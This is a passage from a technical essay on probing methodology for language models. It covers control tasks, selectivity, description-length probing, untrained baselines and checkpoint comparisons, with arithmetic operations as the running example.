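The gap was negative for most models and layers. Li and Subramani take a negative gap to mean that the non-linear probe's extra capacity captures spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure. The inflection results fit this interpretation, since the non-linear probe learned more random labels and gained almost nothing on the real ones. But the linear probe was already close to 97%, leaving almost no room for improvement, so the gap mainly compares how well the two probes memorize. Even the positive gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B arose because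 the non-linear probe did worse on random labels.

A negative gap is harder to interpret for lexemes. In Llama-3-8B, the non-linear probe raised accuracy from 79.6% to 85.7%, while control accuracy rose from 65.0% to 77.8%. The six-point gain could come from memorization or from information that the model stores in a form no linear boundary can separate. Turkish was an exception, with a positive gap in several model families, especially for lexemes.

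Low selectivity is similarly ambiguous. Li and Subramani attribute the low selectivity for lexemes mostly to surface correlations, but it could also come from the task. A word form nearly always belongs to one lexeme, so identifying lexemes is a lookup from word to label, just like the control task. In Chinese, where words hardly inflect, the two tasks are practically the same. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B identified Chinese lexemes with 98.3% accuracy a quarter of the way through the network, with a selectivity of zero. In Russian, where one lexeme has many forms, selectivity reached 0.22 in the same model.

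They also probed saved checkpoints of two base models, OLMo-2-7B from step 5,000 to step 734,000 and Pythia-6.9B from step 1 to step 111,000. Accuracy for inflection was high from the start, while its selectivity rose quickly over the first few checkpoints and then levelled off. Accuracy for lexemes fell as training went on, although their selectivity slowly rose. When selectivity rises without a matching rise in accuracy, control accuracy must have fallen, so much of the change was that individual words became harder to recognize. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports a different pattern for two smaller Pythia models, in which control scores barely moved and selectivity followed the real score. A study that tracks operations through pretraining should therefore report both scores. (Pythia's high accuracy after a single step is also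 a reason to probe untrained networks.)

Finally, Li and Subramani shifted hidden states from one inflection towards another. In most models, this flipped the inflection their probe predicted in at least 98% of cases, but it doesn't show that the model's own output would change.

### A control task for operations

A control task that gives each word a random label works poorly for arithmetic. If the probe reads the last token and every prompt ends in the same one, every problem gets the same control label. Assigning random labels by operation sign doesn't work either. Three signs can receive three labels in 27 ways. Six of these just rename the real labels, and the others merge two or three operations, which makes the control task easier than the real one. A probe would then have a selectivity of about zero or less even if the model separated the operations perfectly, much as with Chinese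 lexemes.

It makes more sense to treat a whole problem as the "word". "7 + 5 =", "seven plus five equals" and the story in which Mia buys apples could all get the random label "subtract", while 7 × 5 gets its own random label. A researcher can train the control probe on symbols and number words and test it on stories. To beat chance, the probe has to recognize each problem across wordings and remember its label.

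This control is informative only if the same problems occur in training and testing. If the test problems have new operands, their control labels are new random draws that no probe could predict. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning*, some probes predicted statistics of word sequences that had not occurred in training. The control probes did worse than guessing the average, so selectivity was higher than the real score.

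For this reason, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, left out control tasks. They trained linear probes on base and tuned models to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in both the training and test sets. That prevents the probe from memorizing words, but it doesn't show that the model counted the letters. If a hidden state recorded the letter at each position, a linear probe could add up the p's in "apple" itself, just as it can compute c − a − b.

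A researcher can also randomize labels using a feature that the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with a state's position in written-out reasoning. The first control gave all states at a position the same random label. The second shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe could learn only how common each label was there. In arithmetic, the sentence template could replace position. If every template contains each operation equally often, the second control should score at chance, and a higher score would mean the problems are unbalanced.

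None of these controls catches the opening example, where a linear probe identifies the operation correctly 99.5% of the time even though the hidden state doesn't contain it. With random labels on new problems, the probe's accuracy is about 33%, so its selectivity is about 66 points, almost the highest possible. The probe passes because control tasks detect memorization, and it relies on arithmetic instead.

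### Is there a difference between reading and working out?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that information theory makes no difference between reading a property from a representation and learning the task. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where T is the label, R is the hidden state, and H measures uncertainty in bits. With three equally common operations, H(T) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

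The network computes R from the prompt, so R can't contain more information about the label than the prompt does. If different prompts also produce different hidden states, which is almost certain for vectors of real numbers, one could in principle recover the prompt from R, so R doesn't contain less information either. At any layer where this condition holds, the hidden state for "7 + 5 =" therefore contains all 1.58 bits about the operation. On this view, even a perfect probe would teach us only about arithmetic notation, not about the model.

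*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) with a formula that clarifies what a probe's score then means:

cross-entropy of the probe = H(T) − I(T; R) + error of the probe

For problems with visible signs, the first two terms cancel, so the cross-entropy consists entirely of probe error. A probe can therefore measure only how hard the operation is to extract.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to choosing probes by selectivity. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's training label, or the most common label if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though remembering words is part of knowing a language.

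Their own experiments show why ease of extraction still matters. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText vectors, which ignore a word's context. In English, the part of speech had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Their best probes left 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain for BERT of 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it did 4.2% worse. Their theory rules out a worse result, because BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as the word alone. The probes could not extract all of that information with the training data they had. The researchers concluded that future work should define ease of extraction more rigorously.

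This is also the best reply to their objection. The next layer of a network can do only limited computation too, so it matters how easily a distinction can be read from the vector. In arithmetic, the operands and answer together determine the operation in nearly all cases, so no probe could find much more information about it in the rest of the hidden state. Whether a model represents the operation separately therefore depends on the form of the representation rather than the amount of information in it.

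### Counting the bits a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how easily labels can be extracted from hidden states. Imagine that two people have the same hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. Without a probe, sending each label takes log₂ K bits for K classes. With a probe, it takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label, so a confident correct prediction needs few bits.

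The receiver also needs the probe. In the online version of the method, both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states), summed from i = 1 to S − 1

Here S is the number of blocks, tᵢ is the number of labels sent after i blocks, and pᵢ is the probe trained on those labels.

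This example uses 800 arithmetic problems with three operations and two imaginary models. The probe learns the operation quickly in one model and slowly in the other. The table gives the typical probability of the correct label (the geometric mean) and the resulting code length.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 0.33: 158.5 bits | 0.33: 158.5 bits |
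| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.90: 15.2 bits | 0.40: 132.2 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.97: 8.8 bits | 0.60: 147.4 bits |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.99: 5.8 bits | 0.85: 93.8 bits |
| Total | | 188.3 bits | 531.9 bits |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,268 bits. After training on all 800 problems, both probes might be 99% accurate, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the two models.

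Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task. At ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random tags was longer (302 kilobits against 173). Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings at that layer, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. A second version of the method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results.

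Description length is thus a more dependable guide to ease of extraction than accuracy or selectivity, but it doesn't solve the problem in the opening example. A probe needs only a few weights and a few dozen problems to learn that c − a − b separates the operations, so the description length would be short.

### Asking for a different computation

The experiment that best tests whether a probe does its own computation uses programs. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program came after five pairs of starting and final grids, and the text left out the grids in between. While the model wrote new programs, probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe reached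 63.2%, and a probe with two hidden layers reached 82.3%.

The hidden states might have recorded only the starting grid and the commands, leaving the probe to run the program. To test this, Jin and Rinard trained new probes on the same hidden states with different meanings for the commands. If the states recorded only the grid and the commands, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the real ones. The new probes were less accurate, which suggests that the states reflect what the commands do. This inference depends on the new meanings being no harder to compute than the real ones.

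For arithmetic, a researcher could train probes on other labels that combine the operands and answer, such as whether a + c is greater than 3b. In the opening example, a linear probe can predict this label perfectly. If probes on real hidden states predicted the operation much better than a range of such labels, the probe would be unlikely to be working out the operation itself. The labels would need similar margins, because small differences are harder to detect than large ones when the values of a, b and c are only approximate.

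### Five controls, in order of use

| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New operands in the test set | Memorized problems | Cues in the wording, and rules such as c − a − b that work for any numbers |
| 2. Shuffled labels | Leaks from training to test data | Anything in the prompt that predicts the operation |
| 3. Probe on raw input features | The listed surface cues, if this probe fails | Cues missing from the list |
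| 4. Probe on decoded operands and answer | Arithmetic on those three values, if this probe fails | Numbers stored in forms that the decoder misses |
| 5. Probe size and training-set curves | Success that requires a large probe or many examples | Easy computations by a small probe |

For the first control, problems with the same operands, such as 7 × 5 and 7 + 5, must stay on the same side of the split. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how much this can matter for large probes. It used probes with 1,024 hidden units on prompts for simple tasks, and reports that 72% of the probes that had learned something about their training set had memorized it. Researchers should also count distinct inputs, because some of the study's test sets had about 80 prompts made from only 10 inputs in eight templates.

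When the labels are shuffled, a probe's held-out accuracy should fall to chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes that detected whether a count was odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, and with shuffled labels they averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%. A higher score would point to an error, such as the same problems appearing in both the training and test sets. This control doesn't measure a probe's capacity, because even a huge probe can't predict shuffled labels for new problems. Capacity is measured by how accurately the probe fits the shuffled training labels, which Cover's theorem predicts for linear probes.

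The third control is a classifier that uses only surface features of the prompt, without the model's hidden states. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of whether models have seen test questions in training, requires the strongest such classifier as well as a control with random labels. For operations, the features would include signs, words, prompt length and the numbers in any worked examples. With visible signs, this classifier scores 100%, so a probe on hidden states can't beat it. The comparison is informative only where surface cues fail, as they should on an unseen wording. With an invented symbol, a linear classifier can identify the operation from the numbers in an example such as 7 # 5 = 12, so the fourth control is necessary.

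For that control, a researcher trains linear regressions to recover a, b and c from the hidden state, then trains an operation probe on only those three recovered values. If this probe does as well as one trained on the full hidden state, there is no evidence of a separate representation of the operation. If the full probe does clearly better, it is using other information in the hidden state, but that could still be the sign or a number in a form that linear regression can miss, such as a position on a circle.

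For some problems, a probe can't work out the operation from the operands and answer. 9 + 0 and 9 − 0 have the same operands and answer, so a probe that tells them apart must be using something else. If an invented symbol replaces both signs, the probe can't be using the sign either. Another useful pair is "first minus second" and "second minus first", where 7 # 5 is either 2 or −2. If each operand is equally often the larger one, the operands a and b and the answer c have the same averages under both rules, and a linear probe on these values does no better than chance. This is the XOR arrangement again, because the rule depends on whether "a is larger than b" and "c is positive" are both true or both false, or only one is true.

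Another option is to reverse the probe. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes an "encoding probe", which predicts the hidden state from labelled features. A researcher could predict it from a, b and c, then add the operation as a fourth feature and measure the improvement on new problems. In the opening example the improvement is zero, even though an ordinary probe is 99.5% accurate. This test can mislead if the number features are incomplete. For example, if the model stores the last digit of the answer but the features omit it, adding the operation may improve the prediction only because it helps predict that digit.

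For the last control, a sensible sequence is a linear probe, then one with about 10 hidden units, then a large one, each trained on, say, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 problems. If a linear probe succeeds after training on 100 problems, memorization is an unlikely explanation. If only a large probe trained on thousands of examples succeeds, the model may store the operation in a complicated form, or the probe may have learned to work out the operation itself.

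## Showing that pretraining produced the separation

Even when a probe passes all five controls, the information it detects may not come from pretraining. To check, a researcher runs the same probe on an untrained baseline, a network with the same architecture but random weights. Untrained networks often score surprisingly well.

### Why random weights support good probes

A network with random weights scrambles its input but loses little of it. Each token starts as its own random vector. Attention then spreads almost evenly over the tokens, because random weights give no token a much higher score than the others. Leaving out the feed-forward network, the hidden state at the equals sign of "7 + 5 =" after one layer is roughly

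h ≈ e(=) + ¼ M [ e(7) + e(+) + e(5) + e(=) ]

where e is a token's starting vector and M is a random matrix. Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign changes the state by ¼ M [ e(−) − e(+) ], whatever the operands are. A linear probe only has to find that one direction. The operands barely interfere, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64. The gap between the two signs is dozens of times larger than the spread from the operands.

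A plain average of the tokens would lose their order, so 7 − 5 would look the same as 5 − 7. Real untrained networks keep at least some of the order, because their layers combine each token with its position. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this by probing Pythia-6.9B for indirect objects. In "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", the next word should be "Jane". Every prompt had a counterpart with the same words and the two roles swapped, so the answer could not be worked out from the words alone. A logistic regression probe for whether the recipient was the first or second name was already 92.8% accurate at initialization.

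A probe on an untrained network can even learn to do the arithmetic itself. For prompts such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84? Answer:", a probe on untrained Pythia-6.9B identified the position of the larger number with 86% accuracy. Nothing in a random network marks 84 as larger than 64. He and colleagues think the probe learned a value for each number from its token, which was possible because the training and test sets shared individual numbers, though not pairs. They conclude that the probe's perfect score on the final model doesn't show that the model encodes the comparison.

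A probe for hidden operators could use the same method on an example like 7 # 5 = 12, by learning a value for each number and computing c − a − b. Testing on numbers that are absent from the probe's training set prevents this, since an untrained network's vector for an unseen number is arbitrary. This works only if the tokenizer gives each number its own token. If it splits numbers into digits, all ten digits will occur in training. But networks also learn about the size of numbers during pretraining. A pretrained network could therefore beat the untrained baseline because it represents numbers better, while the probe still works out the operation. The control that uses decoded operands and answers is still needed alongside the untrained baseline.

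### What training adds when the digits are visible

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) compared trained and random networks on arithmetic targets that depend on the input in a known way. Small transformers took the digits of a number n as input and produced the next number in its Collatz sequence, T(n), which is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. The probes were logistic regressions on the output of the encoder, the half of the network that processes the input. One baseline used an encoder with random weights. Another applied the probe directly to the one-hot digits of n, which have one indicator for each possible digit in each position.

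| Target (base 8) | Probe on one-hot digits | On random encoder | On encoder trained for 2,000 steps | On encoder trained for 160,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n mod 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First carry | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leading digit of T(n) | 60.7% | 85.2% | 93.9% | 99.5% |
| Total carry depth | 86.3% | 90.4% | 94.3% | 99.2% |

In base 8, the remainder of n after division by 16 depends only on the last digit and on whether the digit before it is odd. Any representation that keeps the digits and their positions therefore gives a perfect score, and training can't improve on it. The leading digit of T(n) can depend on every digit of n. For example, 169 is 251 in base 8 and T(169) is 774, while 171 is 253 and T(171) is 1002, so changing only the last digit of n changes the first digit of T(n). Training improves the scores for this leading digit and for the total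 carry depth.

The random encoder also beat the raw digits on the leading digit by almost 25 points. A random layer transforms its input nonlinearly in many arbitrary ways, and a linear probe can combine the results into functions that no weighted sum of digits could express. Comparing the trained encoder only with the raw input would therefore credit training with a gain that random weights also provide. The fully trained encoder beat the raw digits by 39 points, but only 14 of those points came from training.

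How much training seems to add depends on how many labels the probe gets. Gomezjurado Gonzalez fitted classifiers to increasing numbers of labelled integers. A few hundred were enough to read the leading digit of T(n) from the trained encoder, while the random encoder did worse at every training-set size tried. For n mod 8, which is the last digit, both encoders needed about the same number of labels. The effect was stronger when a new decoder (the half of the network that produces the answer) replaced the classifier. With 1,000 training integers, a new decoder reached 96% accuracy on the frozen trained encoder and 27% on the frozen random one. With 50,000, it did equally well on both. All runs used one learning rate, which may not suit the random encoder, and the trained encoder had been trained on shorter numbers than those in the large set. Even so, a comparison at a single training-set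 size can miss most of what pretraining contributed, so it is safer to use a curve over training-set sizes or the codelength measure that summarizes it.

The same targets are partly readable in an untrained language model. In Pythia-160M with random weights, probes at the last input position were 100% accurate for n mod 8 and between 73% and 94% accurate for n mod 16 and T(n) mod 8, where chance is about 6% and 13% respectively. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, accuracy for n mod 16 and T(n) mod 8 was also 100%. Without the untrained network as a comparison, all of that accuracy would have looked like the result of pretraining.

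The running example, "7 + 5 =", is like n mod 8 because the input already contains the label, in this case the plus sign. An untrained network should therefore separate operations written in symbols almost perfectly, which leaves a pretrained network almost no room to do better. The untrained baseline is informative only when no single token determines the operation, or when the probe must transfer to a new wording.

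### Random layers over trained embeddings

The untrained networks above had random embeddings (the starting vectors for the tokens) and random layers. Comparing a pretrained model with them shows whether pretraining contributed anything to the separation. A researcher can also keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the layers above them, and comparing the pretrained model with that network shows whether pretraining contributed anything beyond the embeddings.

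The difference matters most for transfer between wordings. In a fully random network, "+" and "plus" have unrelated vectors, so a probe trained on symbols should score at chance on number words. Pretraining may well give the two similar embeddings, because they occur in similar contexts. Random layers on top of those embeddings would pass the similarity on to the last token, and the probe would transfer even though no layer had learned anything about addition. A model that beats only the fully random baseline might therefore have learned synonyms rather than operations.

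Training can make the vector for a single word carry information about its meaning. He et al. probed the output matrix of Pythia-160M, which has one vector per token, for 35 categories such as nouns for animals. The median accuracy, weighted so that chance is 50%, rose from 49.9% at initialization to 87.4% at the end of training, and all 35 categories were readable by step 1,000 of 143,000. These are output vectors, but the input embeddings probably develop similar categories.

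Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the training/test split lowered the final median to 84.1%. One category, nouns for relations, then stayed at exactly 50% throughout. Its earlier success had come entirely from variants like "dog" and "Dog" appearing in both training and test. "Plus", "Plus" with a leading space and "PLUS" could cause the same problem in a test on operations.

In a model with random layers and trained embeddings, the embeddings can be much larger or smaller than the random ones the layers would normally receive at initialization. This changes how much of the hidden state comes from the token itself rather than its context. Rescaling the embeddings to their average length at initialization avoids this problem.

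### Separation can come before correct answers

A model's answers don't reliably show when it begins to separate two classes. He et al. followed Pythia through pretraining and compared a probe on the last hidden state with the model's own preference between two answers. In the agreement tasks, a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is". In the pronoun task, the probe had to choose between "herself" and "himself", while the model's own score also covered items on singular and plural.

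| Model and task | Probe, untrained | Probe, step 512 | Own answers, step 512 | Own answers, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| 6.9B, agreement across a phrase | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% |
| 1B, agreement across a relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% |
| 6.9B, reflexive pronouns | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% |

In all three agreement rows, the untrained model was near chance, so the probe's high score at step 512 reflects learning. The model's own answers at that step were at chance or below. The model answers by multiplying its hidden state by the output matrix, which was still changing quickly. The probe is fitted to whatever direction separates the classes, and the matrix's vectors for "is" and "are" may not yet have lined up with that direction.

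The researchers also trained four models with 31 million parameters and varied how fast the output matrix learned. When it learned more slowly, the gap between probe and answers was larger early in training. However, this experiment used a different label (how common the next word was) and only one run per setting.

The model's answers don't always lag behind the probe. For reflexive pronouns, the two improved together. For the first two rows, the lag was at most a few hundred steps, because the answers had already improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested.

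A checkpoint that can't yet answer "7 + 5 =" may therefore already separate addition from subtraction, so a study that picks its starting point by arithmetic accuracy could date the separation too late. A study could just as easily overstate how far the model's answers lag behind the separation. On indirect objects, the probe also did far better than the model's answers early in training, but most of that gap existed before training began.

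### When accuracy reaches its ceiling

The changes above happened within the first 1% or so of pretraining. After that, accuracy is often too close to 100% to show anything. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) documents this for OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained mainly on code. Linear probes had to distinguish a Python construct from the same token in another role, such as "for" at the start of a loop from "for" inside a comment. This closely parallels separating an operation from its sign.

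Across 164 constructs, median probe accuracy was 65.3% in the untrained network, 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint (1,000 steps, 4.2 billion tokens), and 99.9% at the end of training (2 trillion tokens). Probes with shuffled labels stayed at 50%, and the test prompts used code structures that were absent from the probes' training data. Accuracy on a harder contrast, between "for" in a loop and "for" in a list comprehension, rose in the same way, from about 70% to 99.9%.

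This is strong evidence that training produced the distinction. But it can't show when, except that it was within the first 1,000 steps, and it can't rank any of the later checkpoints. The model was still changing throughout. Wilam measured each neuron's average response to a construct in its role, minus its response to the same token elsewhere. Around the 20,000th step, the pattern of responses still shifted between neighbouring checkpoints by more than three times as much as it did when the prompts were redrawn. The probe's margin, meaning the distance of a test prompt from the boundary in the probe's own units, also moved:

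| Tokens seen | Median accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 3.2 |
| 4.2 billion | 99.8% | 13.8 |
| 84 billion | 99.9% | 16.5 |
| 2,034 billion | 99.9% | 14.8 |

None of this covers arithmetic. The constructs included Python's binary operations, but these failed a check that both classes had the same probed token, because the tokenizer merges operator symbols with neighbouring characters. The plus sign might likewise not be its own token in a test on "7+5=" without spaces.

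*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) proposes training a probe on clean hidden states, adding Gaussian noise of increasing size σ to every coordinate of the test states, and recording the first σ at which accuracy falls below 60%. A low value of this "critical noise" means the separation is fragile.

For a linear probe, the critical noise is closely related to the margin, because noise can change a prediction only by pushing a state across the boundary. If every test state is on the correct side at distance m, accuracy under noise is Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it falls to 60% when σ is about 4m. So if all the activations double in size, the critical noise doubles too, even though the overlap between the classes does not change.

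The main experiment used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and 240 pairs of sentences that differed in one morally charged word, such as "betrayed" and "greeted". From step 4,000 to step 36,000, accuracy stayed near 95% while the critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7. After correction for the size of the activations, it only rose from 13.8 to 15.0. For this dataset, the corrected measure levelled off just as accuracy did, which weakens the paper's main claim.

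The study also describes three controls that were not run: keeping the charged words in the test pairs out of the training pairs, testing on paraphrases, and swapping in misleading words. It instead reports a transfer test on a second dataset of 200 pairs, in which a mild word changes the meaning of an action, as in lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" someone. The probe was trained on three of the four kinds of sentence and tested on the fourth. This is good evidence for the second dataset, but it doesn't show how much the results for the 240 pairs depend on particular words.

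The transfer test is the most useful part for a study of operations, because its accuracy started near chance and rose slowly enough to follow. Accuracy was 55% in the untrained network, 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% from step 9,000 on. By the end of pretraining it had reached 85%, compared with 60% for a classifier that saw only the words.

Ordinary probe accuracy, by contrast, mostly tracked how easily words gave away the label. Reblitz-Richardson compared the step at which average accuracy reached 70% with the accuracy of a classifier based on single words:

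| Dataset | Words alone | Step at which the probe reached 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One morally charged word | 86% | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 |
| Mild word that changes an action's meaning | 63% | 5,000 |
| Grammatical or not | 59% | 6,000 |

If addition became separable at step 1,000 for problems written in symbols and at step 5,000 for word problems, the difference might reflect only how easily the operation can be identified from the wording.

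### The procedure for the running example

To test whether pretraining produced the separation between operations, a researcher can apply the same test to a series of networks:

1. Choose the problems, the split into training and test sets, and the settings of the probe before looking at any results. Use the same ones throughout.
2. Probe several untrained networks with different random seeds, and one with trained embeddings under random layers. If the developers released the model's own starting weights, include them. Save all random weights, because the same seed may not reproduce them in a later version of the software, as happened to Wilam.
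3. Probe successive checkpoints, with as many as possible from the first 1,000 steps.
4. Probe the final base model. If it had a midtraining stage, also probe the last checkpoint before that stage.
5. Probe the tuned version with the same plain prompts. Its usual chat format adds tokens and changes the last one, so results in that format belong in a separate comparison.

Each network needs its own trained probe, because the directions that separate the operations may differ between networks. Hidden states should be standardized before the probe is trained. Otherwise, a penalty on large weights will handicap the probe on a network with small activations. Results should be reported for every layer of every network, because picking the best layer only for the pretrained model would exaggerate its advantage.

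Invented results for three tests show how to read the differences:

| Network | Symbols, new numbers | Trained on symbols and number words, tested on stories | Hidden operator, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 33% | 34% |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Base model before midtraining | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Final base model | 100% | 90% | 88% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 100% | 91% | 89% |

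The column for symbols contains no evidence about pretraining. On stories, ordinary pretraining raised accuracy by 52 points, but trained embeddings alone account for 17. Only the remaining 35 are evidence that the layers learned something about operations that carries over between wordings. For hidden operators, midtraining added 18 points, so ordinary text accounts for only part of the final base model's result. Tuning added almost nothing in either test.

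Detecting small differences requires large test sets. The 5-point gain from midtraining on stories would be within the range that chance can produce with 300 test problems, but well outside it with 3,000. If the 3,000 problems come from only 20 story templates, they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent problems would, so the uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole templates instead of single problems.

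If accuracy stays at its ceiling for several checkpoints, the researcher can make the test harder or train the probe on fewer problems. Margins and critical noise are also worth reporting if they are corrected for activation size.

### What a tuned model shows about its base model

Many of the clearest results on operations, including those of Cheng and colleagues on word problems, come from tuned models. A separation in a tuned model shows that training as a whole produced it, but not which stage did. Tuning can change a network quickly, as Mamou and colleagues found for parts of speech in BERT. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that 500 steps of fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on the Collatz task from 0 to at least 97%.

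Finding a separation in the tuned model makes it more plausible that the base model has one too, especially if the tuning was light and contained little arithmetic. Not finding one is also inconclusive, since tuning might have weakened a separation that the base model had. If a probe trained on the base model still works on the tuned model without being retrained, tuning left the boundary roughly where it was.

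Few studies compare a base model directly with its tuned version, and those that do measure something other than arithmetic operations. In the Collatz experiment on Pythia-1.4B, a probe predicted n mod 16 and T(n) mod 8 with 100% accuracy before fine-tuning, when the model got no answers right. Much of that accuracy probably doesn't come from pretraining, since both targets depend only on the last two digits of the input and the much smaller Pythia-160M already reached 73 to 94% untrained. There was no untrained 1.4B network for comparison, so the result doesn't establish that pretraining supplied what tuning later uses.

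The wording of the instructions could explain why *Patches of Nonlinearity* found tasks separable in both base and tuned models. Davidson and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model, but they studied which attention heads matter, not separability.

Tuning might also change how well two classes separate without changing accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson tuned an early OLMo-2 1B checkpoint on folk tales, on repetitive statements like "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy for moral wording was 74 or 75% in all three cases. The critical noise, corrected for activation size, was 1.37 after the repetitive statements and 1.75 and 1.87 after the other two texts. This evidence is weak, since the 95% interval for the difference between the statements and the folk tales ran from 0.01 to 0.91, but it is a reason to report margins as well as accuracy when comparing a base model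 with its tuned version.

No published study seems to have probed for addition, subtraction and multiplication in a base model, its tuned version and an untrained network using the same data splits. Such a study would need few resources. Both versions of Llama 3.1 8B are public, an untrained copy can be made by randomly initializing its weights, and the OLMo and Pythia families include checkpoints from during pretraining.

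## What the pretraining objective and data can explain

Comparing a pretrained network with an untrained one can show that pretraining produced the separation between operations, but not why. Pretraining optimizes only next-token prediction, so an explanation has to start from that objective. A derivation shows that next-token prediction makes some concepts linearly separable. For arithmetic operations, the derivation holds at some positions in a text but not at the equals sign, the position most studies examine.

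### The log-odds argument

A language model has an output vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. From the final hidden state h, taken after the last normalization step, it computes the probability of each next token as

P(y) = exp(h · g(y)) / Σ exp(h · g(y′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the ratio of two probabilities the sum cancels, and taking logarithms gives

log [ P(y₁) / P(y₂) ] = h · ( g(y₁) − g(y₂) )

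The left side is positive when y₁ is the more likely next token and negative when y₂ is. The right side is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, like the score of a linear probe. So a flat boundary perpendicular to g(y₁) − g(y₂) separates the texts after which y₁ is more likely from those after which y₂ is.

If a model always gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after a plural subject, and a lower one after a singular subject, then singular and plural are linearly separable in its final hidden state. The output vectors for "is" and "are" already define the boundary, so nobody has to train a probe to find it. This follows from the network's last step alone, so it holds for any architecture with the same last step.

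### Why the argument fails at the equals sign

To apply the argument to operations, we would need two tokens such that the first is more likely than the second after every addition and less likely after every subtraction. But the next token after "=" is the answer, and 3 + 1 and 9 − 5 both equal 4. If the model predicts both answers correctly and with equal confidence, every pair of tokens has the same log-odds after the two problems.

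Combining the log-odds of many tokens doesn't help a probe separate problems that lead to identical predictions. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 output vectors in only 4,096 dimensions, so the differences between them very probably span the whole space. If they do, any probe direction is a weighted sum of these differences, and the probe's score is a weighted sum of log-odds. Every linear probe then gives "3 + 1 =" and "9 − 5 =" the same score if the model's predictions after them are identical. The two final hidden states must also be the same vector, so a non-linear probe can't separate the problems either.

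A model that predicted perfectly would therefore not distinguish the operations in its final hidden state when their answers agree. Real predictions are never quite identical. A model might give 14 slightly more probability after "9 − 5 =" than after "3 + 1 =", because 14 is the answer to 9 + 5. A probe that identifies the operation from the final state when answers match could be detecting these small differences, which may reflect the model's typical mistakes.

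If the answers aren't matched across operations, a probe can do well from the answer alone. For example, adding and subtracting all 36 pairs of different numbers from 1 to 9, with the larger number first, gives 72 problems. A rule that labels every answer up to 6 "subtract" and every answer from 7 upwards "add" gets 63 of them right, or 87.5%. When each addition problem is paired with a subtraction problem that has the same answer, the rule's accuracy drops to 50%.

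### Separation before the output

Earlier layers are different, because a network that answers both 7 + 5 and 7 − 5 correctly has to keep the two problems apart until it has computed the answers. The objective doesn't determine at which token the network keeps this distinction, or whether a flat boundary can separate the two operations. A flat boundary is plausible because attention and feed-forward blocks both begin by multiplying the normalized hidden state by a matrix, so they can easily read a feature that has its own direction. But feed-forward blocks can also combine features non-linearly, so they don't need the operation to have its own direction.

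*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear separation can appear well before the output. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, which had further training after pretraining, 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers. The model wrote each sum from left to right, and the researchers trained probes on the hidden state just before each digit.

Linear probes for the correct digit were near chance up to layer 23 of 36, then jumped above 80% accuracy at about layer 24. The logit lens, which applies the model's output vectors directly to the intermediate states, recovered little until layer 30. So for about six layers, the digits were linearly separable along directions that the output vectors didn't capture.

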